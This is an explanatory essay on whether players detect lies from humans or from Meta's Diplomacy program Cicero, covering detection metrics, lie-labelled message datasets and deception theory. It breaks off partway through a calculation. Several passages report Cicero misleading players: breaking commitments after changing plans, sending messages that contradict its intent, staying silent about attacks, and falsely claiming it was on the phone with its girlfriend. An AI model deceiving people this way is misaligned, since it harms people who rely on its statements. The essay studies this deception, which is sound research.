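# Whether people can tell when AI or human partners lie in Diplomacy and similar negotiation games

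## How lies are told and measured in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954, and people now play it at tournaments, by email and online. Seven players negotiate in private and may break any promise they make. Players need allies to do well, but only one can win outright, so lying is an ordinary part of play. This makes the game useful for studying how well people recognise lies. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in everyday English, so researchers can now also study whether it matters that the liar is a machine.

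Two collections of messages supply most of the evidence. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents 17,289 messages from games among humans. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which two to four humans, told beforehand that a program was taking part, played against copies of Cicero. People have drawn three different conclusions from this evidence and the record of Cicero's earlier games: players miss most lies whoever tells them, players suspect AI more than its conduct warrants, and AI can deceive people without their noticing. They disagree partly because they count different things as lies.

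### The rules that make promises matter

Meta's researchers describe the full rules in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). The players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player with more centres can keep more armies and fleets on the board. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins alone. Most games end sooner, in an agreed draw or at a fixed date. The game has no dice, and according to Renegade Game Studios' rulebook, the only element of chance is the random assignment of powers to players.

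Each unit gets one order per turn, which can be to hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker against a lone defender achieves nothing. An attack by two units against one succeeds, and the second unit may belong to another player. Players therefore have to talk to each other, since on their own they can rarely make headway against a neighbour who defends competently. Helping is also a sacrifice, because a unit that supports another player's move does nothing for its owner that turn.

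Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can discuss anything. All seven players then submit their orders in secret, and the orders are revealed at the same time. Players don't have to keep their promises, and a player who relied on a broken one finds out only when it is too late to respond. The time for talk varies between studies. The games that Peskov and colleagues studied could last a month, while Wongkamjan and colleagues allowed ten minutes a turn.

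### One promise, from message to orders

Wongkamjan and colleagues' running example shows the sequence. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait to the south. England offers to support a German move into Sweden, writing that the fleet could then take St Petersburg from Russia. Germany agrees.

England has now promised to use its fleet in Norway to support a German fleet's move to Sweden, and Germany has promised to make that move. Each writes its orders in secret. If both keep their word, the German fleet enters Sweden with a strength of two. But Germany could order the fleet to Norway instead. When the orders were revealed, England would learn that its fleet had supported a move Germany never made, and that Germany had attacked it. If Germany also supported the attack with a second unit, England's fleet would have to leave Norway.

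Afterwards, anyone can compare Germany's message with its orders, but the comparison does not establish what Germany intended when it agreed.

### Lies, broken commitments and deception

One way to learn whether a sender means to deceive is to ask when they send the message. In the study by Peskov and colleagues, players wrote to one another through a bot on Discord, a chat service, and the bot held each message until its sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The researchers had defined lying for the players as saying something they knew to be false in order to deceive the listener. There was no middle option, and players were to mark a long message as a lie if it mixed truth with falsehood. A message that its sender marks as a lie is a self-labelled lie. For example, one player called another "a terrific ally", thanked them warmly, and labelled the message a lie.

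These labels depend on players being honest about their lies, though they had little reason to cheat. A $10 bonus for the most successful lies might have tempted some players to mark every message as a lie, but the researchers monitored the games and found nobody marking more than about 20% of messages. A bigger problem is that the label means slightly different things in the two studies. Wongkamjan and colleagues added a "neutral" option for senders and defined lying more loosely, so players also marked hedged remarks about the state of an alliance and anything else they felt was deceptive. If the number of lies differs between the studies, the different instructions may be part of the reason.

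A broken commitment needs no label. It is a move that a player promised in a message and that is absent from that player's final orders, whatever the player intended. Wongkamjan and colleagues write this as a function that takes the value 1 or 0. If $a$ is the action that player $i$ promised to player $j$, and $A^i$ is the set of orders that $i$ finally submitted, then

$$BC(a, A^i) = 1 \text{ if } a \notin A^i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

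Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as promising it. Germany's attack on Norway, after it had agreed to sail to Sweden, scores 1.

Deception, the widest of the three terms, covers any attempt to give another player a false belief, including through true or evasive statements. Wongkamjan and colleagues remark that some top players deliberately deceive without ever saying anything untrue. In a hypothetical case, Germany has decided to attack Norway, England asks about its plans, and Germany replies that Sweden has always been the natural place for a German fleet. The reply may well be true, but it misleads England. A player who took the narrow definition of lying literally could still label it truthful.

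These categories overlap a great deal, but they differ often enough to matter. The compliment to the "terrific ally" was a lie, but it named no move, so no orders could contradict it. Orders can also contradict a statement that the player labelled truthful. In one of the games with Cicero, Germany asked whether the two of them could keep Burgundy clear, and the human playing France said yes and labelled the answer truthful. France then moved into Burgundy. In another, the human playing England said that it was holding London, again with the label "truth", and then moved the army from London to Edinburgh. By the players' own labels, these were honest statements that they later abandoned. To an observer, a mistake in writing the orders would look the same, and so would a false claim to have made one.

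Whether an honest promise that is later dropped without notice counts as deception depends partly on the definition used. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which Germany agrees with England to enter Sweden, then moves its fleet to Denmark to guard against France without telling England. They count this as deception even if Germany meant no harm, because England may still act on the old promise. A definition that requires an attempt to mislead would exclude this case unless Germany kept quiet on purpose. The choice of definition doesn't change the harm to England, but it can determine whether there was any deception for England to detect.

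### Scoring the receiver

Receivers in both studies also marked each incoming message as true or as a suspected lie during play, before they could see the orders. Combining the sender's intent with the receiver's judgement gives four outcomes, each named by Peskov and colleagues. The table adds numbers for an invented player who receives 1,000 messages, including 50 lies, and suspects 50 messages, 10 of which are lies.

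| | Receiver believes the message | Receiver suspects a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender means it truthfully | Straightforward (910) | Cassandra (40) |
| Sender means it as a lie | Deceived (40) | Caught (10) |

In the data, one player promised another not to message anyone else until the two of them had a plan. The sender meant it, but the recipient marked it as a lie.

When lies are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how readily a player believes people. The invented player judged 920 of the 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 92%. A player who never suspected anyone would miss all 50 lies but still score 95%, by being right about the 950 truthful messages.

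Four other measures help more:

- The hit rate is the share of actual lies that the receiver suspected, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Papers on machine learning call it recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of truthful messages that the receiver suspected, here 40 out of 950, or about 4%.
- Precision is the share of suspected messages that were lies, here 10 out of 50, or 20%.
- Lie F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, counting lies only: $F_1 = 2PH/(P+H)$, where $P$ is precision and $H$ the hit rate. Here it is also 20%.

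The harmonic mean stays low when a player does well on one of its two parts by giving up on the other. Someone who marks every message as a lie has a perfect hit rate, but a precision of 5% and a lie F1 of only about 10%. Someone who never suspects a lie catches none and gets zero by convention. A player who picked 50 messages at random would catch two or three lies on average, for a lie F1 of about 5%. A lie F1 of 20% is therefore poor but well above guessing, which the 92% figure does not show.

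Lie F1 also has a weakness, because it changes with the base rate, the share of all messages that are lies. Suppose the same player, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, joins a game where 200 of 1,000 messages are lies. The player now catches 40 of them and wrongly suspects about 34 truthful messages. Precision rises to 54% and lie F1 to 29%, though the player is no better at telling lies from truth. This can distort comparisons between human and AI senders, since the two may not lie equally often.

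Checking every message against the orders by hand would have taken too long, so Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program that translates each message into the moves it promises and looks for those moves in the final orders. On a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39 as broken commitments. Expert players agreed with 20 of those flags and found 8 cases the program had missed, so its precision was 51% and its hit rate 71%. Some of the false flags came from mistranslation. For instance, Italy agreed to retreat if an enemy dislodged its unit, but the program recorded an unconditional promise to move. The program also cannot detect a false offer of alliance, because such an offer mentions no move. Counts of broken commitments are therefore rough and leave out much of what players lie about.

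Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages true more often than they are. Peskov and colleagues invoke the related "veracity effect" to explain why receivers in their games marked so few messages as lies. But a player can miss most lies without being too trusting. The invented player believed 950 messages, the same number as were true, and so had no truth bias. Yet 40 of the 50 lies got through because the player suspected the wrong messages. Both too little suspicion and suspecting the wrong messages produce a low hit rate, but in the second case more suspicion would do little except create more Cassandras (true messages that are disbelieved).

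### Three questions to put to a player

Researchers can ask whether a message is true, what an opponent will do or say next, or whether the player felt lied to. The answers can differ, as France's promise about Burgundy shows. Suppose Germany marked the promise as true. It was right about the message, since France had labelled it sincere. If Germany also expected to find Burgundy empty, it was wrong about the move. Germany might well have felt lied to once the French army arrived, although France had not labelled the promise a lie.

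Players' orders can also show more doubt than their labels do. A cautious England may think Germany's promise is sincere and still keep a unit back to cover Norway. Peskov and colleagues asked players who had betrayed them only after each game, when everyone had seen all the orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues had players rate how transparently the humans and the AIs had communicated. Such answers record grievances or impressions, which may be what decides whether two players work together again, but they are weak evidence that anyone spotted a lie when they received it.

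### How Cicero produces a message

All of this assumes that the sender has something in mind, and it is less clear what that would be for Cicero. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a program with two main parts. The planning part uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each of the other players will do, then picks Cicero's best moves in response. It also selects, from the moves that the recipient of the next message seems likely to make, the one most valuable to Cicero. Together, these moves form what the researchers call an intent. A language model, trained on messages from some 40,000 human games, then writes a message that fits the intent. In an example from Meta's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), a plan in which England supports France into Burgundy becomes a polite request to England for that support.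 Filters discard candidate messages that are nonsensical, do not match the intent, or would damage Cicero's prospects, for instance by telling a victim about a coming attack. Cicero recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it plays its moves from the latest one.

Cicero is designed to base its messages on the moves it plans at the time, and Bakhtin and colleagues call the resulting dialogue "largely honest and helpful". Cicero can still mislead players in several ways. It can change its plan after making a promise and so break a commitment that was consistent with its earlier plan, much as France did over Burgundy. It can also send a message that contradicts its current plan, because the filter for such mismatches caught only 65% of them in a test on 1,013 expert-annotated messages. Another filter, which protects Cicero's prospects, tends to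 keep it silent about an attack, and this can mislead without any false statement. Some of Cicero's falsehoods are unrelated to moves, as when it told a player after a ten-minute outage that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

A definition based on what the speaker knows to be false fits none of these cases well. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) therefore define a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs of its own. They also say that an honest commitment must be honest when made and upheld afterwards, and they argue from game transcripts that Cicero failed on both counts. Their definition works for judging a system's conduct over many games, but it is harder to apply to a single message, which is what a player has to judge.

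In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, Cicero sent 20,270 messages without labelling any of them as truths or lies. When a human suspected one of these messages, researchers can't tell whether the outcome was Caught (a detected lie) or Cassandra (a doubted truth), so they can't calculate a detection rate for Cicero's lies to compare with the rate for human lies. They can count how often people suspected Cicero and how often it broke commitments. The closest equivalent to a self-labelled lie would be a message that contradicts the intent Cicero held when it wrote it, which researchers could in principle check in the program's logs.

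## The view that players miss most lies

Diplomacy players may miss most lies because they often can't check a written promise until the orders are revealed. The sender may benefit from breaking it, but most messages are true, and questioning every one takes effort. If lies succeed for these reasons, people should miss an AI's lies about as often as a person's. The direct evidence, from Peskov and colleagues, covers only human liars, because Cicero's messages have no labels marking which are lies.

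### The players and their incentives

The researchers wanted people who lied willingly and took pride in doing it well. They recruited from the online Diplomacy community, where they found top-ranked players, board game professionals, Diplomacy theorists, people who had played more than 100 games, and committed beginners. They then invited back those who played well, participated actively and kept up with the labelling. The average participant was a man between 20 and 35 who had played over fifty games. Before the study, the average player claimed to be better than most at lying and at least as good as most at noticing lies.

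Anyone who finished a game received at least $40. The winner received another $24, which the surviving players could split if they agreed to a draw, and the player whose lies fooled people most often received the $10 bonus. Receivers earned nothing directly for catching a lie and faced no penalty for a careless label, though good judgement could still help them in the game.

The 17,289 messages came from twelve games. Peskov and colleagues give totals for nine of them, in which senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages (4.5%) as lies and receivers suspected 566 (4.3%). Receivers suspected about the right number of messages but often picked the wrong ones. In one game that the researchers describe in detail, senders marked 8% of messages as lies and receivers suspected 3%, and the suspected messages were rarely the lies.

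### What players caught in the test games

The clearest count comes from two games that the researchers set aside for testing lie-detection programs. Senders labelled 207 of the 2,475 messages in these games as lies. That is 8.4%, well above the rate in the nine games. Receivers suspected 42 of the 207 lies, or 20%.

The paper does not give the number of false alarms, but it does give the players' lie F1, 22.5%, and the rest follows from that. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives precision in terms of the hit rate:

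$$P = \frac{F_1 H}{2H - F_1} = \frac{0.225 \times 0.203}{0.406 - 0.225} \approx 0.25$$

If the 42 caught lies make up about 25% of all suspected messages, players suspected about 166 messages, about 124 of them truthful. The table's top row comes from the paper, and its bottom row comes from this calculation.

| | Receiver believed it | Receiver suspected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 165 | 42 | 207 |
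| Truthful message | about 2,144 | about 124 | 2,268 |

The derived false-alarm rate is 124 out of 2,268, or about 5.5%. As a check, these numbers imply an F1 of about 93.7% for truthful messages, and averaging that with 22.5% gives 58.1%, the combined score the paper reports for humans.

Players missed four in five lies, but they still did better than chance. Someone who picked 166 messages at random would have caught about 14 lies, a third as many as the players did. Random labelling in the paper has a lie F1 of 14.2%, about what a coin toss for each message would give. Tossing a coin would catch roughly half the lies, more than the players caught, but it would also label more than 1,100 truthful messages as lies.

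One sentence in the paper, which says that humans "spot 93.9% of lies", seems to contradict this. The figure cannot be the hit rate, because players caught 42 of the 207 lies in the paper's own breakdown. According to the next sentence, the figure sounds better than it is because lies are so rare. That caveat fits a score dominated by truthful messages but not a hit rate, which counts only lies and doesn't depend on how many truthful messages surround them. The F1 for truthful messages is about 93.7%, close enough to suggest that the 93.9% is a score of that kind, though the paper doesn't explain where the number came from.

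Players missed lies mostly because they doubted the wrong messages, and gullibility accounts for only a few of the misses. The test games contained 2,268 true messages and players believed about 2,309, so their truth bias was slight. If they had suspected 207 messages, the actual number of lies, and still been right a quarter of the time, they would have caught about 52 lies and missed three in four.

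These figures come from only two games, and messages within a game are not independent. One skilled liar, or one player who labelled every message true, could change the hit rate by several points.

### Lies that players caught and lies they believed

Peskov and colleagues sorted the 207 lies by whether the recipient, the team's best program, both or neither had caught them, and read the messages in each group. Players caught some lies about specific moves. For example, one player falsely wrote "I might be able to support you to Munich", and the recipient suspected a lie. Of the ten lies that both the player and the program caught, half contained the word "support", which seldom appeared in the other groups.

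Players also caught lies that they could check with someone else. One sender wrote "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort", and accused Turkey of stirring up trouble. The recipient, who could ask Turkey or might already have heard Turkey's side, marked the message as a lie. This kind of check is only possible in games where several players talk in private, because two neighbours who are told different stories can compare them.

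The lies that players believed were often warmer and vaguer. They included long apologies, promises of a lasting alliance, and claims that some other country had been spreading disinformation. One player's lie began with "Sorry for the stab earlier" and proposed that the two of them stop France and share in a draw. The recipient believed it. The data page for the study, *Diplomacy*, gives a plainer example. Russia opened a game by offering Turkey an alliance, then agreed to keep the Black Sea free of units. Russia marked both messages as lies, but Turkey believed them. By the following autumn, a Russian fleet was in the Black Sea and Turkey was asking Russia to remove it.

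A promise of lasting friendship is hard to check because it doesn't involve a specific move. A player who is offered support into Munich, however, can look at the map and judge whether the move would benefit the person offering it.

This pattern does not always hold, however. The lie about Turkey, which the player caught, blamed another country for making trouble, and so did some of the lies that players tended to believe. One of the lies that fooled both player and program was about as specific as the offer of Munich. The sender claimed to be considering an early attack on England and asked for help with it. The researchers identified these themes by reading the messages and give no count of how many lies of each kind players caught. Half of ten messages is only five, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

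### Lie detection outside the game

Psychologists have spent decades asking people to tell lies from truths, mostly in laboratories. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 short messages from 16 strangers, usually on video. Judges averaged 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. The highest average for any group making lie-or-truth judgements was 73%.

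Diplomacy players caught 20% of lies and laboratory judges caught 47%, but the judges also suspected lies much more often, so these rates alone don't show that the players were worse at telling lies from truth. In nearly all the laboratory studies, half the messages were lies, and the judges called about 43% of messages lies. They wrongly doubted 39% of truthful messages, compared with 5.5% for the Diplomacy players.

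Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from willingness to suspect, has a measure for this situation. It is written $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who cannot tell lies from truth at all scores zero. The Diplomacy figures give

$$d' = z(0.203) - z(0.055) \approx -0.83 + 1.60 = 0.77,$$

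and the same calculation on Bond and DePaulo's averages gives about 0.23. In more familiar terms, someone with the players' $d'$ who leaned neither way would get about 65% right on a test with equal numbers of lies and truths. The laboratory figure corresponds to about 55%.

This comparison is rough because it pools many people with different habits and assumes their doubts follow a particular distribution. Still, the gap is large, and there are good reasons to expect one. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the sender, whereas a Diplomacy player may have corresponded with the sender for weeks, can see who would gain from an attack, and can ask the neighbours. With this information, players seem to have been better than laboratory judges at telling lies from truth, but they missed more lies because they marked so few messages as false.

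Only about 12% of the groups that Bond and DePaulo examined had any special incentive to catch lies, so the laboratory judges might have done better if they had cared more. *Why Don't People Lie More* describes an experiment in which students at the University of California, San Diego recorded 200 videos, telling the truth or lying about a news event. Online participants had an incentive to judge each video correctly, but they also did little better than chance. This makes it less likely that Peskov and colleagues' players missed lies merely because nobody paid them to look, though judging a stranger's video is very different from judging an ally of several weeks.

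#### The presumption of honesty

The best-known explanation for these results is truth-default theory, proposed by Timothy Levine (2014), a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma. According to the theory, people ordinarily presume that others are honest, and the thought that someone might be lying does not occur to them until something triggers it. Levine named several triggers in a later article, which the defence lawyer Targow (2020) quoted in *Appellant’s Second Supplemental Brief* in a California murder appeal. The triggers include a known motive to lie, a suspicious manner, a statement that the listener already knows to be false, and a warning from a third party.

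In his first experiment, which he ran with a colleague as a graduate student, Levine made some participants suspicious, but even they believed more than they doubted. He took this habit of believing others for lazy thinking. He later decided that it was useful, because communication could not work without it and most people are honest most of the time.

The theory includes the veracity effect, in which people who lean towards belief judge truths more accurately than lies. Their overall accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of lies they face. About 88% of the Diplomacy players' judgements in the test games were correct. If half the messages had been lies and the players' hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, only 57% would have been correct. Because of this effect, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, emphasises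 the even split between lies and truths in most experiments.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in the most recent restatement of this view, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect a lie. Most laboratory tests rule out both and contain far more lies than ordinary conversation. Diplomacy is closer to ordinary life on each point, because lies are fairly rare and players get evidence every turn when they see the orders. The lies about what Turkey had said fit Levine's account well, because the players who caught these lies could check the claims against what other people told them.

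Levine's theory fits less well in other respects. Everyone in Diplomacy has an obvious motive to lie, which is one of Levine's triggers, and all the players know it. On a strict reading of the theory, they should be on guard from the first message. They may have been, and still have found most messages believable after thinking about them. Levine allows for this, since a person can stop presuming honesty automatically and still believe more often than not. The labels record only the player's verdict, so they can't show whether the player presumed honesty or thought the message over.

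Making judges warier does not by itself make them better at telling which messages are false. Markowitz and Levine also had four language models judge 700 statements, first unaided and then with access to the main writings on one of seven theories of deception. Depending on the theory, the models judged between 32% and 88% of statements to be true, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 54.5% with the theories and 54.6% without. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths.

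If this account is right, there is some reason to expect people to miss an AI's lies too. Players can catch a lie by asking another player or looking at the map, whether a human or an AI wrote it. This inference could fail if people read an AI's messages with different expectations, or if an AI lied more often or about different things.

### Whether trusting is a mistake

Someone might object that the players were reasonable to trust each other. When 95% of messages are true, believing a message is usually correct, and a player who doubted everyone would find no allies. A player who believed every message in the two test games would have been right 91.6% of the time, while the real players were right 88% of the time.

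Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, however, and in Diplomacy they are not. Call the cost of believing a lie $M$, the cost of doubting a true message $W$, and the probability that a given message is a lie $p$. Doubting the message is the better choice when

$$pM > (1-p)W, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{M}{W} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If a player knows only that 5% of messages are lies, doubting a message is worthwhile only if believing a lie does more than 19 times as much harm as doubting the truth. In the test games, a quarter of the messages that players suspected were lies, so for those messages the ratio falls to three. That threshold seems modest when believing a false promise can lose a home territory, so the players' suspicions may have been worthwhile even though three out of four were wrong.

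To catch many more lies, players would have had to doubt many more truthful messages. On the signal detection model, a player with the same ability would have had to doubt about 22% of truthful messages to catch half the lies in the test games. That comes to some 500 messages, or nearly five false suspicions for each lie caught. Few players would want to doubt honest partners that often in a game where everyone needs allies.

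Psychologists disagree about how people arrive at this trust. In his adaptive lie detector account, Street argues that people make informed judgements using whatever information they have, and rely on context when that information is weak, as most cues are. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare this account with Levine's and find that the two predict much the same behaviour. In Street's account, people weigh evidence in a roughly Bayesian way, through the same process whether they end up believing or doubting, whereas in Levine's they believe passively until a trigger makes them stop. Under both theories, trust is a sensible adaptation, so the players' low rate of suspicion is not a defect in itself.

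A weakness of the argument from base rates is that 5% is an average over all messages, including greetings and jokes as well as promises about Munich. A sensible player would not apply the same figure to small talk and to an ally's assurance just before attacking would benefit that ally, because liars choose when to lie. In the game that Peskov and colleagues describe in detail, Italy lied to all its remaining rivals in the final year about accepting a draw, and that year had more lies than any other. Italy had already deceived several players, yet the others marked its messages as truthful. The base rate for the whole game is a poor reason to believe Italy at that point.

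So the objection explains why it can be reasonable for players to suspect few messages, but it doesn't change how many lies they miss. Players who trust people who are usually honest will be right nearly all the time, but they will miss the lie when someone stays honest until the stakes are high.

### What the labels may have changed

The other serious objection is that the study's method differs from ordinary play. For up to a month, Peskov and colleagues' players had to mark each message they sent as true or false and judge each one they received. People playing Diplomacy at home don't have to do either. Levine calls checking every piece of incoming information "an unthinkable burden" in *When to believe lies*, an IAI essay on his theory, and the players' task was close to that.

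Constant reminders that a message might be false should make people more suspicious, if they have any effect. If so, players in an ordinary game would notice even fewer lies, and the 20% figure would be too high. But labeling can also become a habit, and a player with dozens of messages may press the button for "true" without much thought, particularly when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. In that case, the labels would not reflect suspicions that the player had.

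A long conversation that Peskov and colleagues print in full suggests that this happened. Italy, an expert, spent a game advising Germany, a first-time player. Italy marked about fifty of its messages to Germany as lies, and Germany marked one of them as a suspected lie. Taken at face value, Germany caught about 2% of the lies.

Germany's messages show suspicion that its labels hardly reflect. Well before the end, it accused Italy of playing it off against England and told Italy that its appeals to gratitude reeked of dishonesty, yet it kept marking Italy's replies as true. Afterwards, Germany said it had known that Italy was passing on its moves because England had been forwarding Italy's most incriminating messages. The transcript doesn't show when the forwarding began, and players sometimes claim after the fact to have known all along, but Germany wrote its accusations during the game.

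It would also be odd to expect anyone to catch some of the lies in this conversation. Italy correctly explained how to order a convoy but labelled the message a lie, perhaps because the advice served a plan against Germany. Germany marked the explanation as true, and it was an accurate statement of the rules. The study's scoring counts this as a successful deception.

Players also sometimes marked messages as lies without suspecting deception. Early on, Germany said that it had been away "brewing lagers", and Italy announced that it would mark this as untrue, though it didn't think Germany meant to deceive anyone. When Italy told Germany "You are my favorite", Germany marked it as a lie and explained that Austria was obviously the favourite. This joke was the only time in the conversation that Germany marked a truthful message from Italy as a lie. If other players also labelled messages as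 lies in jest, some of the 124 false alarms in the test games were not real suspicions.

Having to label lies may also affect the sender. Some people dislike calling their own statements lies and might choose a misleading truth instead, though the $10 bonus encouraged the opposite. Peskov and colleagues had experienced players help design an interface that would annoy people as little as possible, and they made most of the payment depend on finishing the game so that people would put up with it. They did not run matching games without labels, which they would have needed to measure the effect.

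For players in the test games to have seen through half the lies, they would need to have privately doubted 62 of the 165 lies they marked as true. This is possible, since the Italian game shows that one player could account for dozens of such messages. The 20% figure is reliable as a count of the lies that players marked, but it is probably too low as an estimate of the lies they doubted. Doubting a player's conduct in general, as Germany doubted Italy's, is also less useful than knowing which message is false. Germany was still telling Italy its own moves while accusing it.

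## The view that players suspect AI more than its conduct warrants

In the all-human games, players suspected about as many messages as were lies, though often the wrong ones. People who played against Cicero marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other humans, yet Cicero broke promises about moves only half as often as the humans did. Wongkamjan and colleagues reported this contrast, which is the main evidence that people distrust an AI player more than it deserves. However, it compares suspicions of every kind of falsehood with a count of only broken promises about moves.

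### Twenty-four games with Cicero

The 24 games had 168 seats, seven in each. People took 69, with two to four in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, including Discord and Reddit, and paid them at least $70 per game, which lasted about three hours. A game usually ended after fourteen movement turns of ten minutes each. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

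Players knew from the start that a program was taking part, but they had to guess which opponents it controlled, and they became fairly good at guessing. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned moves so the researchers could see whether a conversation changed their minds. They also labelled every message they sent or received.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Suspected lies | Detected broken commitments |
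|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | no labels | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | no labels | 77 (0.6%) |

Players suspected 19 of Cicero's messages for every broken commitment the researchers' program found in its messages to humans. The ratio was about five to one for messages between humans.

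These percentages pool all the messages, so a few very suspicious people could have accounted for many of the 1,005 suspicions. But every game had at least two humans, so someone who distrusted everybody would have raised both percentages.

### How a program finds a broken promise

The last column depends on the earlier test for broken commitments. The rate for each pair is the number of messages that fail the test, divided by all the messages that passed between them:

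$$R_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{N_{i \to j}} \sum_{m} BC(a_m, A^i)$$

Here $N_{i \to j}$ is the number of messages that player $i$ sent to player $j$, $a_m$ is the move promised in message $m$, and $BC$ is 1 if that move is missing from the final orders $A^i$ and 0 otherwise. A message that promises nothing also counts as 0.

Finding $a_m$ in ordinary English is the hard part. Wongkamjan and colleagues used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that reduces a sentence to concepts and the roles that link them. When England writes to Germany, "I will support you there", the AMR contains an act of supporting, with England as the supporter and Germany as the supported. A language model, the parser, translates each message into AMR. The program then turns the AMR into an order such as "F SKA - SWE" (the fleet in the Skagerrak moves to Sweden) and looks for that order among the ones submitted.

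To train the parser, annotators marked up 8,878 utterances from human games. About half contained no move, and only 598 gave a move in full. The rest left something out, such as a unit's starting position. In 562 cases the speaker agreed to something without saying what it was. Players omit these details because they are looking at the same map.

The researchers scored the parser with Smatch, which measures how much its output overlaps with a human annotator's, from 0 to 100. An off-the-shelf parser scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages raised this to 61.9. Supplying the names of sender and recipient, and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names, raised it to 66.6, but the parser still misreads parts of many messages.

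### Errors and blind spots in the count

In the sample that experts checked, the program flagged 39 broken commitments and the experts found 28. If that proportion held throughout the data, the true rates of broken commitments would be about 0.55% for Cicero and 1.1% for humans, so Cicero would still break them half as often.

That correction assumes the program makes the same mistakes about Cicero's messages as about humans' messages. The accuracy test pooled the two, so nobody knows whether it does. Cicero's advantage would disappear if flags against it were right twice as often as flags against humans and the program missed the same share of lies from each. This is plausible, because the parser was trained on human messages and sometimes produces a made-up move when someone just replies "Sure".

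The appendix allows a check that doesn't rely on the parser. Experts flagged 28 of 4,792 messages from all senders as breaking a promise. In a table of 1,611 messages sent by humans, they flagged 16. If both tables cover the same four games, as their sizes suggest, the other 12 flags belong to 3,181 messages from Cicero. The experts would then have flagged about 1.0% of human messages and 0.4% of Cicero's. The numbers are small and the match between the tables is an inference, but the difference is in the same direction as the one the parser found.

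A second problem is that the rates are calculated per message, while promises would be the natural unit. A player who sends ten jokes and breaks one promise has a lower rate than a player who breaks one promise and sends nothing else. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's conversation as more transactional than a human's. If that means more of its messages contain promises, its record per promise is even better. They don't report how many promises each side made.

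*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of a different game of negotiation and conquest, does measure reliability per deal. People followed through on 65.4% of their deals, and a matched set of AI agents followed through on 70.2%. The margins of error overlap slightly, so this is weak evidence that people are the less reliable partners.

The detector also cannot detect a false promise of alliance. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed working together, and the human playing Italy answered "Of course!" without meaning it. The detector also has difficulty with longer negotiations because it processes only one previous message. In another game, Germany and France agreed over several messages to keep units away from their border, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr.

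Many lies in Diplomacy are not about moves, so any method that starts from moves will miss a large share of them. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used keywords to sort the 842 self-labelled lies in the all-human games, and classified only 286, about a third, as deceptive moves. They also built a lie detector that estimates whether a proposal is too good to be true. In a test, it missed 61 of 80 lies, and 41 of those 61 contained no proposal that the program could translate into its formal notation.

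Because this method misses some lies, the humans in the Cicero games look more honest than they were. The same may be true of Cicero, since its false statements often have nothing to do with a promised move.

### How well players caught each other's lies

Players' suspicions of Cicero deserve little weight, because players were poor at spotting lies from humans. Humans sent one another 45 messages that they labelled as lies, and the recipients suspected five. Wongkamjan and colleagues report this as 0.2%, which is five divided by all 2,276 messages, but it is 11% of the lies.

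The recipients also suspected 157 of the other 2,231 messages, or 7%.

| | Receiver believed it | Receiver suspected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled lie | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Any other message | 2,074 | 157 | 2,231 |

Someone who picked 162 messages at random would have caught three lies on average, and five or more about 20% of the time. The players' $d'$, the measure of ability used earlier, was about 0.25, compared with 0.77 in the two all-human test games.

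These players caught five of the 45 human lies, showing no clear ability to tell which human messages were lies, but this doesn't establish that Cicero's presence made people worse at detecting them. With so few lies, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 4% to 24%, which includes the 20% from the test games. The settings also differed. Players had only ten minutes in which to compare stories with a neighbour, and lies made up only 2% of the messages between humans, so there were few to find.

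The same figures help with a different question, which is whether players suspected Cicero more simply because it lied more. Let $p$ be the share of Cicero's messages that were lies. If players had judged Cicero exactly as they judged humans, with hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, they would have suspected this share of its messages:

$$S = pH + (1-p)F$$

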